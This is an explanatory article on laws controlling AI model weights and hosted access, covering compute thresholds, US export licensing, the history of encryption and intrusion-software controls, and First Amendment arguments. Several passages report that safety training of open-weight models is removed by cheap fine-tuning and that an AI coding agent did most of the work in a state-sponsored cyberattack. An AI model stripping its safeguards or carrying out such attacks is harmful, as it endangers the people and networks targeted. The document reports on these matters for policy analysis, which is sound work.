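# Export and possession controls on dangerous AI capabilities and model weights

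## What is controlled, and by what legal means

Export and possession controls on AI are laws and government orders that limit who may hold, transfer or use an AI model, on the ground that the model could help someone do serious harm. In January 2025 the United States published a licence rule for the most powerful models. In June 2026 it told the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before letting any foreign person use its two most advanced models, and in October 2026 China drafted its own export controls. British law makes it an offence to possess an AI image generator made to produce child abuse images.

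Most of these measures reuse legal instruments that governments created for machine tools, chemicals and firearms. These instruments are difficult to apply to AI models because a model is a computer file rather than a physical object.

### Weights and hosted access

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the part of a model that determines its behaviour and costs the most to produce. The program that runs them is short by comparison and often public, so a person with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

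A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and offer hosted access, which lets customers send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) and receive only the answers. A model offered this way is called closed. If the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight. People often call such models open source, but the term is loose because many developers don't release the training data or much of the code.

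Whether a developer hosts a model or releases its weights determines what anyone can do about later misuse. Toh and Jain point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that a host can watch how customers use the model, cap their requests, cut them off, repair a failed safeguard or retire the model. The host can do none of this to a copy that someone else has downloaded. Governments can also act on a closed model through its host. Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that after the June 2026 order, Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones and disabled both models for everyone.

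Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can undo that training by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on a small set of new examples. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues reversed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A regulator therefore learns little about the versions in circulation from a safety test of the original release. Researchers have also removed the protections of a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, but in that case the developer can notice the attack and close the account.

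Licence terms do little to control how open-weight models are used. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues note allegations that its open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the release of weights as irreversible. The same lack of developer control benefits honest users, who can run an open-weight model privately on their own machines, adapt it to a neglected language, or audit it without the developer's permission. Any control on publishing weights reduces these benefits.

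### Why a file is hard to contain

A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A 10-gigabit line, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries 10 billion bits a second and can transfer the file in 1,600 seconds, just under 27 minutes.

Developers can also store each number in fewer bits. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored in a four-bit format. The software developer Simon Willison put the download at 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The same line would carry that in about 21 minutes.

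Running the file is harder than moving it, because a server has to keep all 1.56 terabytes where specialised chips can read them quickly. Few individuals own such a server, but others can rent the use of one. By 27 July, Willison had found seven companies selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter.

Export controls on physical goods rely on ports, freight papers and customs officers, none of which are involved when a file is sent abroad electronically. A control on model weights therefore depends on the holder's willingness to comply and the security of the holder's computers, with control over the necessary chips as a backup.

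### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

An inspector cannot read off from a file of weights how dangerous the model is. Legislators have therefore looked for something they can measure, and the usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The standard estimate, in the form that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives it, is:

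C ≈ 6 × N × T

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and T is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it processes in training. The six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter when the model reads a token, one multiplication and one addition, and roughly four more when training works back through the network to correct the weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same rule of thumb. In one of their examples, training a model of 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

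The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token. Many large models now consist of sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens. One uses all of its 8.59 billion parameters for each token, while the other uses 3.83 billion of its 32.14 billion. By the formula, training took about 5.4 × 10^23 operations for the first and about 2.4 × 10^23 for the second, so the model with nearly four times as many parameters took less than half as many operations to train.

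The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. In the United States, an executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The licence rule of the same month also used the 10^26 figure.

Compute has practical advantages as a legal test. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), regulators can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when no one can yet test the model. But *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that any compute threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous.

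Both conditions are weakening. Developers are learning to spread training over many small sites. Better methods also get more from each operation, so a fixed number of operations yields a more capable model every year. A model can gain further ability after training if its user lets it reason for longer or try a problem many times, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the main threshold regimes do not address this. When a developer trains one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation, the Commission's method lets the developer leave out the compute that went into the parent model, so a capable student model can appear to have required little compute.

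Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, could well fall below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, so its initial training would have to cover about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, about fifteen times as many as the two LLM-jp-4 models processed.

Compute is a still poorer guide to specialised models. In another of the Commission's examples, an image generator with a billion parameters took around 10^23 operations to train, a hundredth of the European threshold. A compute limit designed for frontier language models will not catch a tool for making abuse images. It can also catch models that pose little danger, since a very large training run may produce a model with no particular capacity for harm. Toh and Jain accept compute as a coarse first screen but would decide the serious cases by testing directly for dangerous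 capabilities. Compute seems too imprecise for more than that first screen.

### Where a state can act

A model passes through several hands between its training and any harm, and a government can intervene at each stage.

| Point of control | Typical instrument | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Duty to notify, or a licence to train | The developer reports a large training run or asks permission for it | Misses capable models below the threshold |
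| Holding | Possession offence, or a duty to secure | People may not keep the file, or must guard it against theft | Copies are easy to hide |
| Transferring | Export licence | The holder asks permission before the file goes abroad | Cannot retrieve copies already public |
| Giving access | Licence or order addressed to the host | The host screens, refuses or cuts off users | Does not touch people who run their own copy |
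| Using | Ordinary criminal law | Nobody may commit the attack or the abuse | Usually comes after the harm |

These legal instruments differ in how much they burden people who have done nothing wrong. A licensing requirement forbids an act until an official permits it, so the applicant bears the delay. An outright prohibition forbids the act without offering any way to get permission. A possession offence makes it a crime to hold the item, so the prosecutor need not show that the defendant caused or intended harm. Of these instruments, it reaches furthest against private individuals and can apply earliest. A duty to secure lets the holder keep the item but requires them to safeguard it.

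European law combines several of these legal means. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission and report serious incidents, which the Commission interprets to include the theft of model parameters. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require them to recall a model from the market. A recall would shut down a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it can stop further official distribution without removing existing copies.

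### How a US export licence works

American controls on civilian goods with military uses rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act gives the president broad authority with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

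An exporter first checks whether the item appears on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number. The January 2025 rule created the number 4E091 for model weights. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the item, where it is going, who will receive it and for what purpose. The rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

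BIS's *Part 750* sets the timetable for license applications. BIS has nine days to make a first check, after which it may decide the case or send it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. They have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and BIS treats a department that doesn't respond in time as having no objection. Disputes go through a series of committees and can reach the president. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting certain delays, such as time spent negotiating conditions with the applicant. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 62 days across about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025.

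A licence covers only the item, parties and use described in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice. If BIS intends to refuse an application, it sends the applicant its reasons in writing. The applicant has 20 days to reply and, once the refusal is final, 45 days to appeal.

BIS often announces in advance how it will review licence applications. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a licence unless there is a problem. Under case-by-case review, the outcome is open. Under a presumption of denial, BIS will refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. International missile guidelines, summarised in the Federal Register (2021), apply a "strong presumption of denial" to the most sensitive missile items and case-by-case review to lesser ones. The 2025 rule on model weights favoured a list of allied countries and presumed denial everywhere else, according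 to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. A presumption of denial comes close to a ban, but BIS can make an exception for a single buyer without rewriting the rule. It can also relax the review policy while keeping the item on the control list, as it did for some advanced chips in January 2026.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats releasing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If an engineer from India on a temporary work visa reads controlled design files in California, the employer has exported them to India. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents or to people with protected status, such as refugees. It also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so whether the rule covers a file can depend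 on whether officials classify it as technology or as software. The 2025 rule classified model weights as technology but required no licence for deemed exports of them.

Three more terms recur in the AI cases. In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company that it needs a licence, without publishing a general rule. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain items made abroad with US technology. The published exclusion removes information already available to the public from the scope of the EAR, which is why the EAR mostly do not cover open-weight models. Hosted access does not fit this vocabulary well, because a foreign customer who sends a question to a server in Virginia receives an answer but does not receive the weights.

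### The harms, and the other motives

Governments usually invoke four dangers. Cyberattack is the best documented. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, with the agent carrying out most of the tactical work. Open-weight models have some of the same ability. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American assessment in which Kimi K3 fully breached a simulated corporate network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. On biological weapons, BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. Sexual abuse imagery is a present harm rather than a future catastrophe, since offenders can already make it with small models on home computers. The fourth danger is military use by a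 rival state, which GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives as the reason for American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

A state may restrict a model to prevent its holder from harming other people, or to keep its own companies and armed forces ahead. American export law serves both purposes. The statute, as printed on govinfo, directs officials to refuse a licence for any export that would significantly damage the US defence industrial base. BIS must also report each year on how its controls affect the country's scientific and technological leadership. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Miller & Chevalier, calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack", including models, to every country willing to join an American alliance. That policy makes more sense if the administration is concerned about who depends on whom for AI than if it fears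 the models themselves.

Whether a rule binds people at home is a rough guide to whether it is meant to protect people from harm or to protect a market lead. A possession offence applies to every resident, whereas an export licence requirement leaves an American company free to keep and run a file it may not send abroad without permission. The test is imperfect, since a foreign army may pose a real danger to others that a domestic company does not. But protecting people from harm is a far stronger ground for limiting private liberty than protecting a market lead, and supporters of a control that does both tend to use the stronger ground to justify all of it.

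## Earlier export controls on encryption and intrusion software

Encryption was the software that most worried American export officials before AI models. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its serious users were governments and armed forces, but from the 1970s university researchers and software companies also developed strong methods. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed, quotes a State Department official who justified export controls on the grounds that unrestricted exports would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep information from the United States. The official mentioned terrorists and drug smugglers as well as foreign armies.

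The government therefore put encryption software on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons. Anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications.

### Encryption as a munition

Whether an exporter got a licence depended largely on the length of the encryption key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. From 1992, officials quickly approved mass-market programs that used certain ciphers with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

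Even then, 40-bit keys gave little protection. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, recovered the key to a Netscape session in eight days with about 120 workstations. By January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student, Ian Goldberg, could break a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours. In 1996 Lotus, a software company owned by IBM, reached a compromise with the government. Its foreign customers got 64-bit keys, but the NSA received 24 of the bits in encrypted form and had only the other 40 to guess.

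Limits on key length constrained companies that wanted to sell abroad legally, but had less effect on people who gave software away. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Others posted it on the internet, and copies soon left the country. In 1993 federal prosecutors in California began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

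The controls also treated the same source code differently on paper and on disk. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. In 1997 supporters legally carried a printed copy of a later version to Europe, where volunteers scanned about 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program. According to the Ninth Circuit, the government reserved a right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan.

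At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's EAR, but the rules for it remained stricter than those for other software. Posting encryption software on the internet counted as an export unless the poster took steps to keep foreigners out. The rules also withheld exclusions that applied to other software, including those for published programs, university research and products already available abroad. Clinton argued in his order that encryption software needed controlling because of what it does, whatever information it might also convey, an argument that has returned in the debate over AI. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for officials with legal authority to obtain a user's key.

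The limits lasted only three more years. Few customers wanted a product with key recovery. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Software companies complained that the controls shut them out of a growing foreign market and pointed out that criminals and terrorists could already use strong programs written overseas, as the Los Angeles Times' *Government Is Dealt Blow on Encryption Code Restraints* reported in May 1999. The second objection was probably the most damaging, because an export ban cannot keep foreigners from getting something that other countries also make. Many members of Congress backed bills to lift the controls.

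In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its export controls on encryption. Companies could now sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review, and anyone could post encryption source code online after notifying the government.

The controls had still delayed the spread of strong encryption. Companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product, so for much of the decade people outside the United States, and some inside it, used weaker encryption than they could have had. The amount of intelligence the NSA gained from this delay is not public. The controls also left a security flaw that researchers discovered in 2015. Attackers could trick modern browsers and servers into using the old export-grade keys, because software still supported them fifteen years after the rules changed.

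### Bernstein, Junger and Karn

Three Americans sued over the right to share source code, arguing that it was speech and that the export rules made them ask permission to publish it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules or orders that block speech in advance. Requiring a licence to publish is one kind of prior restraint.

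As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it, two programs in C, and English instructions that restated the programs almost line by line. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all of these, and accepted that the paper was exempt only after he sued in February 1995. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code counted as speech. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes this as the first such ruling. She later found both the State and Commerce Departments' rules unconstitutional.

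In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until a compiler translates it into object code. Cryptographers exchange source code much as mathematicians exchange equations, and the majority considered it protected even though it can also perform a function. The panel left open whether object code was speech. It also rejected the idea that a rule confined to exports burdened only foreigners, because the right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak.

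The panel then objected to how the licensing scheme worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, and the judges thought this standard hardly constrained them. The rules set a 90-day limit for decisions but no limit once an application reached the president, and applicants could not ask a court to review the final decision. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that such a scheme may delay speech only for a short, fixed period and must allow a quick appeal in which the censor has to prove the need for suppression, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

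In September 1999, less than five months after this ruling, the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and their order, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), withdrew the May opinion. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Patel ruled against him in July 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning he had no sufficient injury of his own. Some later accounts wrongly say that he settled.

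Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, taught a course on computers and the law that covered encryption. He wanted to post his encryption programs on his website and worried that the export rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students to the class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter with encryption code but might need a licence to send it electronically. He sued and lost in the district court, where the judge considered code more functional than expressive.

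In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. The three judges agreed that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Unlike the Bernstein opinion, this one still stands, and it binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. But the judges added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in controlling it. They didn't decide whether the licence rule was constitutional. Because the government had just changed the rules, they told the lower court to first decide whether Junger could still challenge them.

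The government did better against Phil Karn, an engineer who in 1994 asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department said he could export the book. When he then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, it said the disk was a munition. In March 1996 Judge Charles Richey in Washington dismissed Karn's suit. Richey assumed that the code was speech but upheld the rule under a test from a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. The test allows the government to restrict conduct that carries a message if it has an important aim unrelated to the message and limits speech no more than that aim requires. An appeals court sent the case back after control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, and the rules of 2000 allowed the export before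 any higher court had ruled on Karn's speech claim.

Many programmers took the slogan "code is speech" from these cases, but it goes further than what the courts decided. No appeals court has ruled, in an opinion still in force, on whether the government may require a licence to export source code. In later cases, judges have often accepted that code can be speech but upheld the restriction anyway. In 2001, for example, another appeals court treated a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs as speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

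### Whether model weights count as speech

Weights resemble Snuffle in that a person can post them online and a stranger's computer can use them. But the fact that people read source code persuaded the Bernstein panel, and people do not read weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights serve as instructions to a machine and that nobody uses them to explain ideas, which would make them closer to object code. Someone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the code for a toy model, but even an expert learns nothing from reading its weights.

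The PGP volunteers worked from 6,000 printed pages that a programmer could read and correct. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Printed at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, they would fill about a billion pages, and a programmer would learn nothing about how the model works by reading them.

Rozenshtein argues that weights do not become speech just because researchers study them, even if releasing them tells other researchers about a model more precisely than any paper could. He borrows this answer from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised the Junger decision. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, and committing a bank robbery is the most instructive way to learn about bank robbery. If an object became speech because it conveys information about itself, everything would be speech. Rozenshtein responds similarly to the comparison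 with scientific data. Even if the First Amendment protects the raw readings of a seismograph, people mainly use weights to run a model and only rarely as a description of the world.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. The first is when someone releases weights as a protest against AI regulation. A court would then apply a test like the one in Karn's case, and the government could still win. The second and more important exception is when a limit on weights keeps people from using a model at all. This might violate the users' rights, just as a ban on a video game would even though nobody reads the game's object code. Rozenshtein thought this unlikely to arise because most people use models over a network and don't need the weights. That answer was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now, because the government also restricted hosted access in June 2026.

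Civil liberties groups draw a different lesson from the encryption cases. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment might require it to tailor its policy on open models. After the June order, EFF argued in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (2026) that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the encryption controls did. EFF says that people need software tools to speak, and that officials can easily abuse export controls imposed without clear and fair standards. It accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation. But EFF doesn't answer Rozenshtein's point that nobody reads weights. Its complaint about standards depends on that answer, because the Bernstein panel demanded safeguards only after deciding that source code was expression.

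*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), by a lawyer at the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, starts from what models produce and relies on two lines of Supreme Court decisions. The first protects a right to receive information. In 1965 the court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The second protects editors, and Barthold argues that a company edits when it chooses training data and decides what its model will refuse. The state also may not censor indirectly by pressuring an intermediary. In 1959 the court overturned the conviction of a bookseller for an obscene book in his shop, because a seller who was liable for every book would stock fewer and the public would have less to read.

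Barthold writes about outputs, but the argument can extend to weights, since a person who runs an open-weight model at home receives information from it and a ban on the weights would stop that. The extension works best for models that mostly answer questions. It works badly for the ability that has worried governments most, because a model that breaks into a network by itself is sending commands to other machines, with no reader involved. Courts haven't accepted even the argument about outputs. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to hold, at an early stage of the case, that a chatbot's words were speech, and the parties later settled.

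Rozenshtein seems to be right about weights by themselves, and the users of models have a stronger claim to constitutional protection. Some supporters of such protection for AI have reached a similar view. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as saying that supporters need to move beyond "code is speech" and find cases showing that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression.

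### What a licence scheme would need

*Governing AI R&D*, by Mark and Scher (2025), considers which AI controls an American court would uphold. It reaches the same conclusion as Rozenshtein on weights, but finds that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, because engineers write, read and discuss them. An export rule that covered only weights would therefore be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one that also covered training code or research papers. Mark and Scher still advise legislators to assume strong protection for all three, since a court may disagree with their analysis and strike down the law after years of litigation.

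If a court finds that a control restricts speech, what the government must show to defend it depends on the form of the control. The table follows Mark and Scher's account.

| Form of control | Example in AI | What the government must show or provide |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publication (classic prior restraint) | Declaring AI research secret | Publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
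| Licence (administrative prior restraint) | Permission to release weights or offer hosted access | Clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a court, and the burden of justifying a refusal |
| Rule based on content (strict scrutiny) | A test of what a model may say about pathogens | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Rule neutral as to content (intermediate scrutiny) | A limit based on what the software can do | The rule is substantially related to an important interest |

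Governments rarely pass the first test. The Nixon administration failed it in 1971 when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a district court did stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar material. Mark and Scher doubted that the government could show comparable danger from AI research, because AI had not yet caused destruction on that scale. There is more evidence of harm now, particularly from cyberattacks, though it would still take several steps to turn a research paper into an attack.

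Mark and Scher think a licence for releasing models has much better prospects. A court could treat it as content-neutral because it concerns what the software does, and preventing catastrophic misuse would then easily count as an important interest. Safety tests make this less certain, since an examiner who asks whether a model will explain how to make a bioweapon is judging text by its content. If a court did not treat the licence as neutral, Mark and Scher would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. The government didn't have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that the government can restrict speech now to prevent a future harm, and they expect courts to find the threat of AI-assisted biological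 weapons more convincing than that of losing human control. But *Holder* may not apply to a developer who publishes weights for everyone, because that developer is not working with a terrorist group, and the court stressed that people could still speak independently in such groups' favour.

The safeguards in the second row come largely from cases about film censorship and permits for public events, and current export law falls short of them. BIS still has broad discretion over national security and foreign policy, and its 90-day limit has exceptions. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS from the statute under which courts ordinarily review agency decisions, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. The Bernstein panel objected to much the same features in 1999. If weights were speech, a licence rule with these procedures would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.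 Courts don't require all the safeguards for a content-neutral rule on the time, place and manner of speech, which gives the government another reason to describe its controls in terms of function.

Trevino and Nikolich (2026) argue in *Securing the Weights* that weights are predominantly functional and that distributing them is conduct that the First Amendment does not protect. They treat model outputs separately and see a place there for listeners' rights. If courts accepted the argument about weights, most of this analysis would not apply, because a licence for weights would not be a prior restraint and would need neither heightened scrutiny nor the special safeguards.

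There are still reasons to want the safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, regards weights as the part of an AI system that best fits export law, but still calls on Congress to write a licensing law with meaningful standards and a defined process. Mark and Scher also expect courts to require new legislation before an agency takes on a power this large. Their analysis is early. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, introduced the first version, Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, as a starting point.

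For now, people who publish open weights in the United States depend more on the export rules' exclusion for published material than on the Constitution. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the exclusion as a way of writing First Amendment values into the rules. The government could narrow it. It withheld the exclusion from encryption software in 1996, and no court ruling against that decision still stands.

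### The 2013 control on intrusion software

Other countries later tried to control hacking tools but had trouble describing them. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. It issues no licences and cannot force a member to act, so the lists take effect only through each member's own laws. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists. European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists, and the United Kingdom proposed the control to require licences for such sales.

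To meet the definition, software had to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protective measures. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it carried out instructions from outside. Most exploits work in this last way. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, and security researchers routinely write exploits to prove that a flaw is real.

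The drafters tried to spare researchers by leaving intrusion software itself off the list. They controlled the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, and the technology for developing it. This protected researchers less than the drafters had hoped. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to find weak points in their networks before criminals do, use commercial tools that generate and deliver exploits. "Technology" in export law includes technical information, so a detailed explanation of how to exploit a flaw could need a licence. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might therefore need a licence before warning the company. Because the lists exempt published information, the same researcher could have published the details without a licence, even though criminals could then read them.

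European states adopted the control with little public argument. In the United States, BIS proposed a stricter version in May 2015, with a policy of presumptive denial for products that used flaws unknown to the software's maker. Many security companies and researchers objected. Google told BIS that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, partly because its security staff worked in many countries and shared information about such flaws every day. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard could not be sure of complying with Japan's rules, so it withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers would have handed over newly found flaws for manufacturers to fix.

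A licence requirement restrains a spyware seller only if the seller's government is willing to refuse licences. Hacking Team, a company that the drafters of the controls had in mind, kept exporting under a general licence from Italy that covered many countries. Italy withdrew the licence only in 2016, after a leak of the company's files had revealed its customers.

The United States did not adopt the 2015 proposal and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate, with security researchers advising its delegation. In December 2017 the members made two main changes. They changed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which describes a spyware operator's equipment better than a tester's. They also exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The amended controls therefore depend partly on why someone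 is sharing the information, whereas the original ones depended only on what the software could do.

BIS published a new rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. A licence exception in the rule lets companies send most of these tools to most countries without applying for a licence, but many sales to governments that the United States distrusts still need one.

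## The US licence requirement for closed model weights, 2025 to 2026

The controls on intrusion software described what a program could do, and that description covered many researchers the drafters had not meant to restrict. For its first control on AI models, BIS used a numerical threshold instead. The control was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which lawyers usually call the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it.

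Most of the rule concerned advanced chips. Companies would need permission to send them to any country, and much of the world would face quotas. A shorter part covered AI model weights, and Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) calls it the first export control on them.

### Where BIS drew the line

BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to obtain. Developers often publish a model's architecture, and a competitor can work out much of the supporting code. Without trained weights, the program produces meaningless output, and training new ones takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. BIS reasoned that a hostile state or group that could get neither the weights nor the chips would struggle to use the most advanced models. It added that anyone who holds the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards.

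The new classification number, 4E091, covered the parameters of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. "Parameters" meant any value a model learns in training. The operation count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but excluded data collection and preparation.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations for two reasons. It thought a control on smaller models would be ineffective, because companies already stored the weights of such models in many countries and foreign developers offered models of similar strength. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security, such as building weapons or mounting cyberattacks. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

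WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) reports that BIS did not believe any existing model met the test, although it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. BIS saw value in acting early because letting the most powerful weights spread abroad in stages would give officials and developers time to study the risks of each generation and build safeguards before the next. Early action also spared companies from seeking permission for weights they had already placed overseas.

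### Licences, allies and secure buildings

A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any foreign country, or to pass them from one company to another within a foreign country. The regulatory text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set a presumption of denial for any recipient that was based outside 19 places or whose ultimate parent company was. These were the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland.

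BIS justified the presumption of denial by the harm that a single mistake could cause. A terrorist organisation that obtained a model's weights could permanently use all of the model's capabilities, and once the weights had leaked, it would be difficult to stop further copying. BIS's explanation of the rule was not entirely consistent about who would face this policy. In one passage BIS applied it to every application, but in another it promised a presumption of approval for the listed countries. The regulatory text limits the presumption of denial to recipients based outside those countries, which matches the second passage at least on that point.

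Recipients based in listed countries would seldom have needed to apply, because BIS created a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. Under the exception, a company could send controlled weights abroad without a licence if it met three conditions:

- The recipient, or its ultimate parent, was based in a listed country.
- The recipient was located outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
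- The building that stored the weights met BIS's security standards, which applied from January 2026.

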